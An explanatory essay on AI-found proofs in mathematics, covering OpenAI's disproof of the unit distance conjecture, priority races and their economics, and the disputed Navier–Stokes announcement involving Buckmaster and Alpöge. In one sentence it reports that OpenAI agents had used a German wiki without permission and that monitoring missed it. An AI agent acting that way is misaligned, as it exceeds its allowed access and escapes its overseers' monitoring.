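Companies do sometimes publicise failures. *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes Anthropic's unsuccessful attempt on the Riemann hypothesis. Claude's first 650 ideas all failed. A second attempt, with about 60 subagents, raised the proven lower bound on the proportion of the zeta function's zeros that satisfy the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. But that is a substantial theorem, and Anthropic might well not have publicised the attempt if it had produced only the 650 failed ideas.

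A problem's appeal to AI companies depends on its fame, but also on how well it suits their models and how easy it is to find. Erdős's questions are mostly in number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, which language models handle better than other areas, and Bloom had gathered them in one place. Other kinds of mathematics have fewer standalone problems to solve. In algebraic geometry, for instance, many researchers spend their careers developing a theory, with no single question whose answer would make a headline. Karthik Ganapathy, who co-wrote the Leiden Declaration, warns in UC San Diego's *A Call for the Ethical Use of AI in Mathematics* that researchers may start to favour questions because they are easy to automate.

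### The unit distance conjecture

OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture is a good example because the problem was famous, the model was unreleased and the company took some care with the announcement.

Among n points in a plane, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart? Equally spaced points on a line give n − 1, and a square grid gives about 2n. In 1946 Erdős got more pairs from the grid by using a distance longer than the gap between neighbouring points. On a large grid of whole-number points, a point away from the edges has 12 others at a distance of exactly 5, because 25 is both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4². Shrinking the grid by a factor of five makes all those distances 1. Larger grids allow distances whose squares are sums of two squares in many more ways, and Erdős's construction gives about n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant. The C/log log n term shrinks towards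 zero as n grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better, and for 80 years nobody found one that did. The best proven upper limit, from 1984, is of the order of n^(4/3).

The model found arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, for infinitely many n, where δ is a fixed positive number. Its proof gave no value for δ, but Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, soon showed that δ = 0.014 works. Although this value is small, it does not shrink as n grows, which is enough to make the conjecture false.

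Erdős's grid points correspond to the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi where a and b are whole numbers. The model replaced them with larger number systems from algebraic number theory. Others had thought of this. The natural approach is to choose one such system and take more and more points from it, but every choice gives Erdős's bound again, which gives no reason to expect that changing the system will help. The model instead fixed the limit on the size of the numbers and used an infinite sequence of ever larger systems. It used theory from the 1960s to show that suitable systems exist.

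OpenAI was testing the model on "a collection of Erdős problems", but did not say how many. Its staff sent the proof to outside specialists, and nine mathematicians wrote a companion paper with a shorter proof and a commentary by each of them. OpenAI published the proof, the companion paper and an abridged version of the model's reasoning on 20 May 2026. The companion paper's bibliography records a visit to Bloom's website on 9 May, so OpenAI probably had the result at least 11 days before publishing it.

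The commentaries in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) are admiring but far from uniform. Alon believes that every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had thought about the problem, and calls the solution an outstanding achievement. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics* without hesitation if a human had written it. Gowers had at first misheard the news, thinking the model had proved the conjecture, and spent an evening wondering whether mathematicians might soon be obsolete. He was relieved to learn that it was a disproof, because a proof would probably have needed a major new idea, whereas he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying a great many things.

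Gowers suggests judging a proof's difficulty by the shortest set of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. If the hints take k bits and the expert then needs time t, the difficulty is something like 2^k + t, since someone without the hints could try all 2^k possibilities. He guesses this proof needs rather few hints. One is to look for a counterexample, which had never occurred to him because he assumed the conjecture was true. Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample and failed to find one, and he warns against calling a proof obvious once it is finished.

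Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the nine, believes that the same experts would have found a counterexample if someone had assembled them a month earlier and they had worked for as long as they spent on the model's proof. She adds that nobody would have had a reason to assemble them. Her claim is hard to test, but it fits Bloom's account of why people missed the construction. A human would have had to do four unlikely things, all of which the model did: work seriously on the problem, try to disprove something Erdős believed, persist with unfamiliar number systems and know the relevant theory.

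OpenAI approached these mathematicians and used some of their praise in its publicity, so they were not a random sample of the profession. But the companion paper also includes Wood's complaints that the result does not show the times AI has wrongly claimed a proof, and that the model's paper does not cite closely related work.

### Quick checks and thinner explanations

The companion paper depended on busy people being willing to help. Victor Wang, one of its authors, says that checking went smoothly because the final argument is only a few pages long, and that participants might have been less willing to examine a longer one. A company announcing ten results, or several hundred, cannot expect nine experts to write about each one.

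Lean solves the company's side of this problem, because a machine check is quick and requires no favours from anyone. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026) reports that for the 1 August announcement, OpenAI posted 249 pages of manuscripts and put complete Lean files for all ten results on a public site under an open licence. It also supplied the model's narration of how it had found each proof. OpenAI said in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that it hoped mathematicians would engage with the results and "place them in context". For the May announcement, the companion paper had done this on the same day. By October OpenAI was releasing hundreds of papers at once, with summaries of the model's reasoning for ten.

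The August announcement also shows what a company can leave out. OpenAI called the results "a selection of ten" and estimated that the tokens needed to find the solutions would cost roughly $2,000. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), who took this to be the cost of each problem, noted that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent money on without success. A Lean certificate does not provide that number. It is still enough for a headline, and the explanation can come later or from somebody else.

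### Why the first solution gets the credit

Long before AI companies took up mathematics, sociologists and philosophers studied the custom of crediting whoever makes a discovery first, which they call the priority rule. In *Priorities in Scientific Discovery* (1957), Robert Merton asked why scientists, even otherwise modest ones, quarrel so bitterly over who was first. He argued that these fights arise because science prizes originality and expects scientists to give their findings away, which leaves recognition as the only property they keep. He thought vanity was a poor explanation, because such a profession will produce fights over priority whatever its members are like.

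The philosopher Michael Strevens defended the priority rule, which rewards only the first person to make a discovery, in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003). Society gains little when something is discovered a second time, so the rule rewards scientists roughly according to what they contribute. It also spreads them across different lines of research, because a crowded line offers each scientist a smaller share of the likely reward, so some have reason to try a less promising one.

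The first half of this argument is weaker in mathematics than in most subjects, because a second proof can be more valuable than the first. In the unit distance case, Sawin read the model's argument and noticed that it could use a single prime number instead of many. Most people will learn this simpler version, but under a strict priority rule he would get no credit for it.

*Mechanisms for (Mis)allocating Scientific Credit* (2011), by the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Sigal Oren, examines how credit steers researchers towards problems. In a small example in the spirit of their model, two researchers each choose between problem A, with an importance of 10, and problem B, with an importance of 6. Each has a 50% chance of solving the problem they choose, and if both solve the same one, each is equally likely to get the credit. If they choose different problems, the expected value of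 their solutions is 5 + 3 = 8. If both choose A, there is a 75% chance that at least one succeeds, so the expected value is 7.5. The field would do better if they split up, but a researcher who joins the other on A can expect 3.75 in credit, against 3 for working alone on B, so both choose A.

Kleinberg and Oren show that a community can correct this by giving some problems more or less credit than their importance deserves. In the example, B would have to earn more than 7.5. Publicity for famous problems generally has the opposite effect because it adds to the reward for A. A company with thousands of agents can work on both A and B at once, but OpenAI's decision to move agents to Navier–Stokes suggests that even its resources were limited enough that it had to choose.

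Good work can get little credit when it comes second. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a system that coordinates many AI agents. Its developers ran the system on the unit distance problem after OpenAI's announcement, using Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro with internet access disabled. After 15 rounds of exploration, it produced a 22-page draft with the same central structure as OpenAI's solution. The developers already knew that the conjecture was false, so they had a better reason to attempt the problem than OpenAI had. Still, a publicly available model had come close to a result that, according to Quanta, shook the mathematical world, and the attempt became a case study in a longer technical paper.

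### What a delay costs

A simple model shows how much pressure this puts on a company that already has a proof. It is only an illustration. Suppose that a rival is working on the same problem and finishes at a constant rate λ, so that its chance of finishing on any given day, if it hasn't already, is about λ. A company that waits D days before announcing then loses priority with probability

1 − e^(−λD).

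If the rival takes 30 days on average, λ is 1/30 per day. A company that spends 60 days writing a clear account of its proof loses the race with probability 1 − e^(−2), or about 86%.

| Delay before announcing | Rival needs 30 days on average | Rival needs a year on average |
|---|---|---|
| 17 hours, the time OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof took to formalise and check in Lean | 2% | 0.2% |
| 11 days, the least that OpenAI probably waited in May | 31% | 3% |
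| 60 days, for a careful explanation | 86% | 15% |

A company gives up almost nothing by running the 17-hour check, even with a rival close behind. It can take the time to write a careful explanation only when no rival is close, and it usually has to guess whether one is. When it hears of a competitor's progress, it immediately raises its estimate of λ. OpenAI began working on Navier–Stokes after a rumour that others had solved two Millennium problems, and it published its solution three days after finding it.

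How much a company loses by delaying also depends on the reward for coming second. If second place earns nothing, a 60-day delay cuts the company's expected reward to about 14% of what it would have been, so the explanation would have to make the result more than seven times as valuable to justify the wait. If second place earns nearly as much as first, the company loses little by waiting.

### Races between biology laboratories

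The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein have measured what the loser of a race gets in structural biology, the study of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Researchers deposit their structures in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which records the date of each deposit and usually keeps the structure confidential until the accompanying paper appears. Two teams can therefore deposit the same structure without knowing of each other, and the records later show that they were racing and which team lost.

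Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that teams that lost a race for priority were less likely to publish in top journals and received 21% fewer citations. In a 2023 draft, they estimated that losing reduced a team's chance of publishing at all by only 2.6%, and concluded that the races are not winner-take-all. The scientists they asked expected a much larger penalty, guessing that being second would reduce a project's citations by 59% (Kellogg Insight, 2025).

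In the delay model, a 60-day write-up must make the result about 22% more valuable to justify the risk if the loser keeps 79% of the reward, but must double its value if the loser keeps only 41%, as the scientists believed. A researcher who underestimates the loser's share will therefore rush work that would have been worth finishing properly.

The second study, Hill and Stein's *Race to the Bottom* (2025), looked for signs of such rushing. The archive gives standard measures of a structure's quality, such as its resolution and how well it fits the experimental data. As the economist Matt Clancy explains in a summary, scientists also report when they took their sample to a synchrotron, the large machine that produces the X-rays, so Hill and Stein could tell who was working on what. They found that the structures with the most scientific potential attracted more competition, were finished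 faster and were of lower quality. Teams in the most competitive races deposited their structures about two months sooner than teams working on less sought-after proteins.

Important structures might simply be harder to determine well, so Hill and Stein looked separately at scientists whose jobs depended less on publication and priority. The pattern was weaker among these scientists, as one would expect if competition caused it. Hill and Stein estimate that improving the low-quality structures has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since the archive opened in 1971.

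In Hill and Stein's formal model, each scientist chooses how much to invest in starting a project and then how long to work on it. More time improves the quality of the work but increases the risk that someone else finishes first. More scientists are willing to invest in problems with greater potential, so λ rises with a problem's potential, and people rush the problems with the most.

Hill and Stein studied human laboratories, and none of their data comes from AI companies or mathematics. Journalists have less use for a second solution than biologists do, so the 21% penalty for finishing second may be far too low for a company. Haste would also do different damage. A rushed protein structure can be inaccurate, but a theorem that has passed a proper Lean check is true however quickly the company announced it. In mathematics, haste is more likely to weaken the explanation and the search for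 earlier work.

### Results that come sooner

In the same model, competition brings the first solution sooner. If two rivals work independently and each finishes at a rate of 1/30 per day, the average wait for the first solution is 15 days, compared with 30 for either of them alone. But both pay for the work, and only one result is new.

András Juhász, a mathematician at Oxford, argues in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that scooping is much older than AI and more common than mathematicians like to admit, and that people should separate their objections to competition from the need for proper attribution. He compares mathematics with medicine, where nobody would want researchers to delay a cure so that they could enjoy finding it. The economist Gans (2026), in *The Mathematicians are struggling*, thinks that mathematicians brought the race on themselves. He points out that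 they set the Millennium problems as a benchmark and never excluded computers, so the AI companies' response was hardly surprising.

Gans is right about the prizes, although the Clay Mathematics Institute's two-year waiting rule rewards acceptance by other mathematicians much more than speed. The comparison with medicine is less convincing for a problem like unit distances. People would die if a cure were released a month late, but the unit distance problem had been open for 80 years, and it is difficult to say who would have been harmed if OpenAI had announced its result in June. Speed matters more when other researchers can build on a result immediately, as they did here. Within weeks, four mathematicians used related techniques to disprove a version of another of Erdős's conjectures, which held that any set of real numbers must have either many different sums or many different products.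 Two of the four, Bloom and Sawin, had helped to write the companion paper.

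## Priority and the Navier–Stokes dispute

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes Millennium problem. About 12 hours earlier, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, had published theorems about closely related equations. The pair had been working for most of a year, partly with OpenAI's products. OpenAI had started a week before, to see what a new model could do. Buckmaster also published a statement about his dealings with the company. OpenAI and Sébastien Bubeck, who led its project, dispute parts of the statement.

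### What each side proved

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid. For a fluid of constant density they are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f, with ∇·u = 0,

where u is the velocity at each point, p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity (the fluid's internal friction) and f is any outside force, such as gravity or a propeller. The second equation means that the fluid cannot be compressed. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts smoothly can develop a singularity, a point where the speed grows without limit in a finite time. They also call this blowup.

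Charles Fefferman of Princeton wrote the official description of the problem, which has four versions, and a proof of any one of them counts as a solution. Versions A and B state that a smooth flow with no outside force stays smooth forever, in unlimited space (A) or in a space that repeats periodically (B). Versions C and D state that, in the same two settings, the flow breaks down for some smooth starting flow and some smooth outside force.

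OpenAI proved C and D. In its example, the fluid starts at rest and a smooth force sets it moving. A vortex forms, spirals inwards and stretches into a thin strand, spinning faster and faster. The energy stays finite because the fast region shrinks. If a roughly round region halves in width as its speed doubles, the energy in each cubic centimetre is multiplied by four but the volume is divided by eight, so the total energy falls by half. The written proof is 166 pages long (Popular AI, 2026, *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem*), and OpenAI published a Lean version with it.

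The official problem requires the outside force, f, to stay smooth, which makes a solution hard to construct. Anyone can write down a flow that blows up, put it into the equation and call whatever is left over f, but f will then normally become infinite too. To keep f smooth, the large terms in the equation have to cancel one another almost exactly while the speed goes to infinity, and OpenAI describes this balance as the main technical challenge. The proof does not show that a flow with no outside force can blow up, so A and B could still be true. However, the forced versions were part of the official problem long before OpenAI attempted it. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that Fefferman was "thrilled that the problem was solved".

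Buckmaster and Alpöge proved blowup under a smooth force for three other systems. The most important is the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations with ν set to zero. The others are the Boussinesq equations, which include buoyancy, and the equations for flow through a porous material such as sand. They believed they also had a proof for a version of Navier–Stokes with weaker friction, but its verification in Lean was unfinished and they held it back. They had not proved blowup for Navier–Stokes itself, and that remaining step was substantial because even a tiny amount of friction changes a fluid's behaviour profoundly.

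OpenAI's agents had also solved an Euler problem on the way to Navier–Stokes, and their version had no outside force. This appears to be the stronger theorem, since a force of zero is also smooth. Howlett reports in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that Bubeck said the agents had reached it by totally different means. Howlett adds that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof does follow a method similar to the pair's.

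### The method of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa

Both groups took their approach from two mathematicians in Spain, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Until recently, few people thought Navier–Stokes could blow up. Opinion began to shift in 2013, when Thomas Hou and Guo Luo found blowup in the Euler equations for a fluid inside a cylinder whose top and bottom halves spin in opposite directions. The cylinder's wall plays a part in that result, but the Millennium problem has no wall. In that case, Fefferman told Quanta Magazine, "it's the fluid doing the crazy stuff".

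Hou and Luo simulated a promising flow on a computer and then accounted for every possible numerical error. Most researchers adopted similar techniques. Martínez-Zoroa instead worked without computers in his 2021 doctoral dissertation, which Córdoba supervised. His method adds together infinitely many flows, or layers, none of which has a singularity, to produce a new flow that does have one. He calls this an "infinite cascade". By 2023 he and Córdoba had used such a cascade to prove blowup for a version of the Euler equations.

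Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had achieved the blowup, but not with a smooth force. Each layer needs only a smooth force, but the combined force can be rough. The same can happen when adding simple waves, such as sin(4ᵏx)/2ᵏ for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each wave is smooth, but it is half as high as the one before and four times as tightly packed, so its steepest slope is twice as great, and the sum is a jagged curve with no definite slope anywhere. If the heights shrink much faster, for example as 2 to the power −k², the sum is smooth. In the fluid problem, each new layer's contribution to the force must likewise shrink extremely fast, even though the layers together must make the speed infinite. Buckmaster and Alpöge overcame this difficulty for Euler, and OpenAI's agents overcame it for Navier–Stokes.

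Everyone involved gives the two Spanish mathematicians credit for the approach. Fefferman called them the heroes of the story, and Buckmaster wrote that Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on recent Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) names a third mathematician, Fan Zheng, and notes that OpenAI's paper cites their work. Martínez-Zoroa said it would have been nice to finish the problem themselves, but he was very happy for Buckmaster.

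### From 15 August to 8 September

Most of the dates are not in dispute, although only one side can vouch for some of them.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | According to |
|---|---|---|
| 15 August | Buckmaster and Alpöge obtain blowup with a smooth force for the Boussinesq and Euler equations | Buckmaster |
| 22 August | They verify the proof in Lean and begin turning it into something readable | Buckmaster |
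| 28 August | OpenAI starts training a new internal model | OpenAI |
| 1 September | OpenAI hears rumours that somebody has solved two Millennium problems, and sets the model to work on all the open ones | OpenAI |
| 3 September | Buckmaster writes to a mathematician at OpenAI about the rumours and says that he and Alpöge will post their work shortly | Buckmaster |
| 4 September | OpenAI asks him to meet that day, and he repeats that he would prefer the following week | Buckmaster |
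| 5 September | The agents find a proof for Navier–Stokes | OpenAI |
| 6 September | OpenAI completes the Lean check, and Buckmaster speaks twice to Bubeck and a colleague | Both |
| 7 September | Just before midnight, Buckmaster announces the pair's results and publishes his statement | Both |
| 8 September | OpenAI publishes its proof, and Bubeck answers Buckmaster | Both |

Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) dates the agents' launch to 28 August. OpenAI says training began that day and the agents launched on 1 September, which fits much better with a proof on 5 September after 88 hours.

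### What OpenAI ran

OpenAI gives two reasons for evaluating its internal model on the Millennium problems: the rumours, and a sudden improvement in the model, which was still in training. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, put more weight on the rumours. He wrote that the company had tried the problem because people online were saying that Anthropic's models had solved one of the Millennium problems.

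The model ran as many agents at once, in groups whose members could message one another. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. OpenAI assigned versions A and B of the Navier–Stokes problem to some groups and versions C and D to others. It also assigned easier problems, and nearly 100 agents solved the unforced Euler problem in about 50 hours. After the switch to Navier–Stokes, the agents had the Euler solution to work from. OpenAI's staff used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. They switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model when it became available.

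The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents running at once. It reached a proof about 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check the Lean version. If all 10,000 agents had run for the full 88 hours, that would be about a century of work for a single agent. The Navier–Stokes work took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens, the word fragments that a model writes. All the problems together took 4.9 million messages and about 300 billion tokens.

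Estimates of the cost vary. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it cracked one of math’s grand challenges* that OpenAI told journalists it had used at least 1,000 times the computing behind some earlier results that cost about $2,000, which implies at least $2 million. Kahn also mentions reports of $22.5 million. Willison priced all 300 billion tokens at the public rate for GPT-6 Astra and got $15 million. At that rate, the Navier–Stokes share would be $6.5 million, close to Bubeck's own estimate of several million dollars.

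In his first message to Alpöge, Bubeck wrote that the model had needed "very little human input". Buckmaster says this was untrue. He learned during the calls that a whole team had worked on the problem, that it had tried several approaches, and that Codex had written even the prompt he was shown. OpenAI's own post confirms that the team steered the model a good deal. Bubeck replies that nobody on the team had research-level expertise in fluid dynamics, so they could not have contributed much to the mathematics. Both may be right, because the staff chose which problems to push and which ideas to circulate, and they could do that without being able to judge a proof about vortices.

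### Two accounts of the same calls

Buckmaster gave his account in a statement. Bubeck gave his in posts on X, which The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* describes in detail.

| Point | Buckmaster | OpenAI and Bubeck | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| When OpenAI began | Only after news of the pair's work had reached it | 1 September, after hearing rumours | Agreed in substance |
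| What OpenAI had heard | Alpöge had received tips that somebody had passed on information about their progress | Rumours that Anthropic had solved two Millennium problems | Unverifiable from outside |
| Whether anyone at OpenAI saw the drafts | He does not know | Nobody did, and neither did the agents | Denied, with no outside check |
| Whether the drafts helped to train the model | He asked twice and got no answer the second time | Unlikely, but OpenAI cannot rule it out | Unresolved |
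| Joint release | OpenAI offered to publish a day after the pair, and he declined | OpenAI offered to let the pair go first | Agreed |
| Alpöge's authorship | Bubeck twice said he wanted Alpöge removed | Bubeck objected only to Alpöge as an author of OpenAI's proof | Disputed |
| Anthropic's part | None, since the work was a personal collaboration | The pair admitted using internal Anthropic models | Disputed |
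| The remark about Buckmaster's career | A threat | A poor choice of words, for which Bubeck apologised | Words agreed, meaning disputed |

OpenAI says it approached Alpöge and Buckmaster because it believed that they too had solved Navier–Stokes, and it wanted to recognise their priority in a joint announcement. Bubeck's first message to Alpöge is consistent with this account, as he wrote that "All the academic accolades for this historic result goes to you and Tristan" and offered to share everything, including the prompts. Bubeck says he was surprised to learn from Buckmaster that the pair had solved Euler instead.

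By Buckmaster's account, OpenAI then made two proposals. Under the first, the pair would post their Euler result, and OpenAI would post its Navier–Stokes result the next day and say that the pair deserved the Clay prize as the "closest humans to the problem". Under the second, after the Euler paper had appeared, Buckmaster alone would write a paper presenting the Navier–Stokes result and acknowledging that an OpenAI model had found it. Buckmaster declined both.

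Alpöge's exclusion caused the most anger. Bubeck denies that he ever asked to remove Alpöge from Alpöge's own work. He says he remarked that "it would be simpler if Levent was not an Anthropic employee" only about a rewrite of OpenAI's proof with Buckmaster as lead author. He says he thought it inappropriate for a competitor's employee to be an author of OpenAI's work. Altman's account is similar. The two sides are closer here than the headlines suggested. Even in Buckmaster's version, he was to write only the Navier–Stokes paper alone, and Alpöge would presumably have remained an author of the Euler paper. The two sides still disagree about whether Bubeck's remarks went further than that.

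Whether the exclusion was fair depends on whose result the paper would have presented. If it was OpenAI's, the company could choose its authors, and offering Buckmaster the lead was unusually generous. But OpenAI was offering him that position because of his joint work with Alpöge, whose share of that work did not depend on his employer. Bubeck's second reason is that the pair had used internal Anthropic models and he could not treat Alpöge as an independent academic. He says he was also considering giving the pair access to OpenAI's unreleased model so that they could try to get from Euler to Navier–Stokes themselves, but did not know how to do that with an Anthropic employee. Buckmaster lists Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra as the tools they used, and says that neither employer was officially involved.

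The calls ended badly. When Buckmaster said he would go public if OpenAI released its result in the way it proposed, Bubeck asked, "Why would you ruin your career?" Buckmaster says Bubeck later added that he didn't have to be nice if Buckmaster didn't want him to be. Bubeck says he was facing "a litany of slander" and a threat to take unfounded accusations to the press, and was asking why anyone would risk a career over them. He says he withdrew the remark at once, and he later apologised for it, calling it an "extremely poor choice of words". He also complains that Alpöge refused to attend any of the meetings. Buckmaster says Alpöge declined to talk privately with Bubeck because Alpöge wanted OpenAI to deal with Buckmaster.

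No independent body had tested either account when The Next Web compared them, and no public inquiry appears to have followed. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026), dated 11 September, takes no position on the dispute. The institute wrote that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that its rules cover both evaluating a solution and assigning credit, a process it called "deliberately unhurried". Although OpenAI will not claim the prize, the institute may eventually have to divide the credit among OpenAI, Buckmaster and Alpöge, and the mathematicians whose method they used. The Fields medallists published their declaration on the same day as the institute's announcement, and OpenAI has since withdrawn from an event at Caltech.

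### Could the drafts have influenced the model?

Buckmaster and Alpöge had put all their drafts for the project into Codex. Buckmaster became suspicious when he heard that OpenAI's proof used an outside force. Almost nobody else he knew of was taking that route, and he did not think a model would arrive at it in a few days from the problem statement alone. But he wrote, "I do not know whether our data was used," and added that he was not accusing anyone of anything.

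The simplest worry is that a person or an agent at OpenAI opened the drafts. OpenAI denies this without qualification. Noam Brown, another of its researchers, wrote that nobody had looked at the pair's prompts and that the model ran on high-security computers without live web access. Outsiders cannot check these claims. The Next Web points out that OpenAI's monitoring had recently missed a case in which its agents used a German wiki without permission, though OpenAI says it monitored and isolated the agents throughout the Navier–Stokes run.

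Training is harder to rule out. A company can train a later model on its customers' conversations, and that model may then be better at the same kind of problem even if nobody has read the conversations. OpenAI concedes in its post that "de-identified data derived from their usage of our products" may have helped to improve its models, though it calls this unlikely. De-identification removes names and other personal details, which protects a patient who asks about an illness but does much less for a mathematician, who mainly wants to protect the idea.

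The dates make this possible but not likely. The pair had their breakthrough on 15 August, 13 days before OpenAI began training the new model, and OpenAI updated the model again during the run. The model could have learned from the breakthrough only if OpenAI had collected the drafts, removed the names and selected them for training within about three weeks at most. Older drafts had been available for much longer. Buckmaster says that progress was slow in the earlier months, but even an unsuccessful draft could have taught a model that two experts thought a smooth force was worth pursuing.

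The similarity could also have arisen innocently. OpenAI says it deliberately assigned versions C and D, which allow a force, to some of its agents. An agent that looked for earlier work on forced blowup would have had good reason to read Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, whose papers were public. Two groups that start from the same papers and try to supply the same missing step will probably produce similar proofs. The resemblance that alarmed Buckmaster is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI's model had learned from his drafts.

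Some of the uncertainty would be easy to remove. According to Popular AI, OpenAI may train on what people type into personal ChatGPT and Codex accounts unless they opt out, but it excludes business products and its API by default. If the pair used only excluded accounts, or had opted out, OpenAI's rules should have kept their drafts out of training. Buckmaster has said he paid for his group's tools from his research funds, but that does not establish which type of account they used. OpenAI could also release the agents' logs. These might show an agent finding the method in a published paper, but not what the model had already learned in training.

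OpenAI had faced a similar question a month earlier. One of the ten results it announced on 1 August was the first example of a non-sofic group, roughly an infinite system of symmetries that finite ones cannot approximate. Andreas Thom, a group theorist at TU Dresden, had been discussing closely related mathematics with ChatGPT, and he asked OpenAI whether the model had been trained on those conversations or had access to them. The CyberSec Guru's *Did OpenAI’s Group Theory Breakthrough Come From a Mathematician’s Private ChatGPT Conversations?* quotes Mark Sellke of OpenAI as replying "that did not happen". After reading the more cautious wording of the Navier–Stokes post, Thom complained publicly that Sellke's answer had misled him. OpenAI had not publicly addressed his posts when Notebookcheck reported them. Sellke may have had good grounds for his answer, but it is difficult to see why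 OpenAI could rule this out for one mathematician's conversations and not for another's.

Willison asks how likely it is that someone who partly solves a Millennium problem with ChatGPT will help train a model that somebody else uses to finish it. Users currently have no way to find out. They also compete with a supplier that keeps its best model to itself. Buckmaster and Alpöge had GPT-5.6 Sol and, towards the end, Astra, while OpenAI had a model it described as significantly more capable than Astra. The European Mathematical Society warmly congratulated OpenAI but called the use of a closed model a major problem for equal opportunities in science.

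### What a rival owes

Even if nobody at OpenAI saw the drafts and they never entered its training data, OpenAI would still have taken up the problem because it heard that somebody else had finished it. Would that be wrong?

Mathematicians have never had a rule that reserves a problem for the people already working on it. Their customs mostly concern keeping confidences and sharing credit, and they have quarrelled about both for centuries. In 1539 Niccolò Tartaglia told Gerolamo Cardano how to solve a type of cubic equation, on condition that he kept it secret. Cardano later learned that Scipione del Ferro had found the method first and considered himself free of the promise. He published the method in 1545, crediting both del Ferro and Tartaglia. Tartaglia was still furious, because he had lost control over when and how the result appeared.

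The 1948 quarrel between Atle Selberg and Paul Erdős is closer to the Navier–Stokes case. Selberg had found a formula that he hoped would lead to an elementary proof of the prime number theorem, which describes how thinly the primes are spread among large numbers. Erdős heard about the formula from a colleague and quickly used it to prove a strong result about the gaps between primes. Selberg combined that result with his own work and had the full proof within days. Erdős wanted a joint paper, but Selberg thought each should publish his own work, and they eventually published separately. Neither had stolen anything, and each had needed the other's work, but the dispute permanently damaged their relationship.

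Other cases have gone well. In 2013 James Maynard, then near the start of his career, and Terence Tao independently found the same new method for studying gaps between primes. Maynard wrote the paper on it, and Tao contributed his version to a large open collaboration. It helped that Tao was already famous and had little to gain from another theorem. An AI company that wants to show what its new model can do has more to gain from one.

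By these standards OpenAI did several things right. It contacted the pair before publishing, offered to let them go first and acknowledged their priority on forced Euler. When it made its first offer, it believed the pair had solved the same problem, and many human rivals would have been less generous. Bubeck says he came to the discussion "following academic norms", and the proposal for coordinated announcements resembles what mathematicians often do when two groups reach a result at about the same time.

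The timing is the weak point. By its own account, OpenAI approached Buckmaster and Alpöge only after it had completed its proof and checked it in Lean. Yet on 3 September, two days into the run, Buckmaster had told a mathematician at OpenAI that he and Alpöge had work they were confident in and would post shortly. He did not name the problem, and warned that people seemed confused about what had been solved. The mathematician replied that details would help "to avoid competing here" and offered free computing power. The part of the reply that Buckmaster quotes does not mention that thousands of agents were already working on every open Millennium problem. The mathematician may not have known this, but OpenAI as a company did, and Buckmaster was being asked to describe unpublished work to a competitor without being told that it was already competing with him.

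Telling him about the run would have done OpenAI very little harm, and he could then have decided whether to publish at once, share his results or carry on. It is harder to argue that OpenAI should have stopped. The pair had no claim on Navier–Stokes that others had to respect, and nobody can say how long a company ought to wait for two people who might not finish. A human group that heard the same rumour on 1 September could have started work without doing anything wrong. But it would almost certainly have had no results by 5 September, and mathematicians have tolerated this sort of competition partly because it used to be slow.

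### Why a rumour is worth more than it was

The rumour was false, since neither Anthropic nor Buckmaster and Alpöge had solved Navier–Stokes, but it still led OpenAI to a correct proof. It reached Buckmaster through a colleague, who had heard it from an analyst in Britain, who had heard it from somebody else.

Willison compares this with computer security, where the programmer Anil Madhavapeddy has argued that a rumour of a bug is now enough to find it. An attacker who hears that a program has an unpatched flaw can have agents search until they find it. Previously, the attacker would have needed to know roughly where to look. Rumours without details were also of limited use in mathematics. A mathematician who heard that someone had solved Navier–Stokes would still have had to guess whether the answer was a proof or a counterexample, with or without a force, and then spend months or years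 on the guess. OpenAI could afford to try all four versions at once. It did not need to know the method, because its agents could search for one, but it needed some reason to think the search was worth paying for.

News that AI has solved a problem is evidence that similar models can solve it, and a company with thousands of idle agents can act on that news the same afternoon. Suppose that a serious attempt costs $6.5 million and that the company gives itself a 1% chance of success. It would spend an average of $650 million for each problem it solved. If it then hears that a rival has solved the problem with a similar model and raises its estimate to 25%, the average falls to $26 million. These probabilities are invented, but any increase in the estimate lowers the average cost.

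OpenAI's model had also improved sharply, so the company might well have tried the Millennium problems soon even without the rumour. Its agents moved to Navier–Stokes in large numbers after the Euler result, which suggested that the problem was within their reach, so the rumour alone did not keep them there. But without the rumour, the run would probably have started later, and Buckmaster and Alpöge might have had the weeks they wanted.

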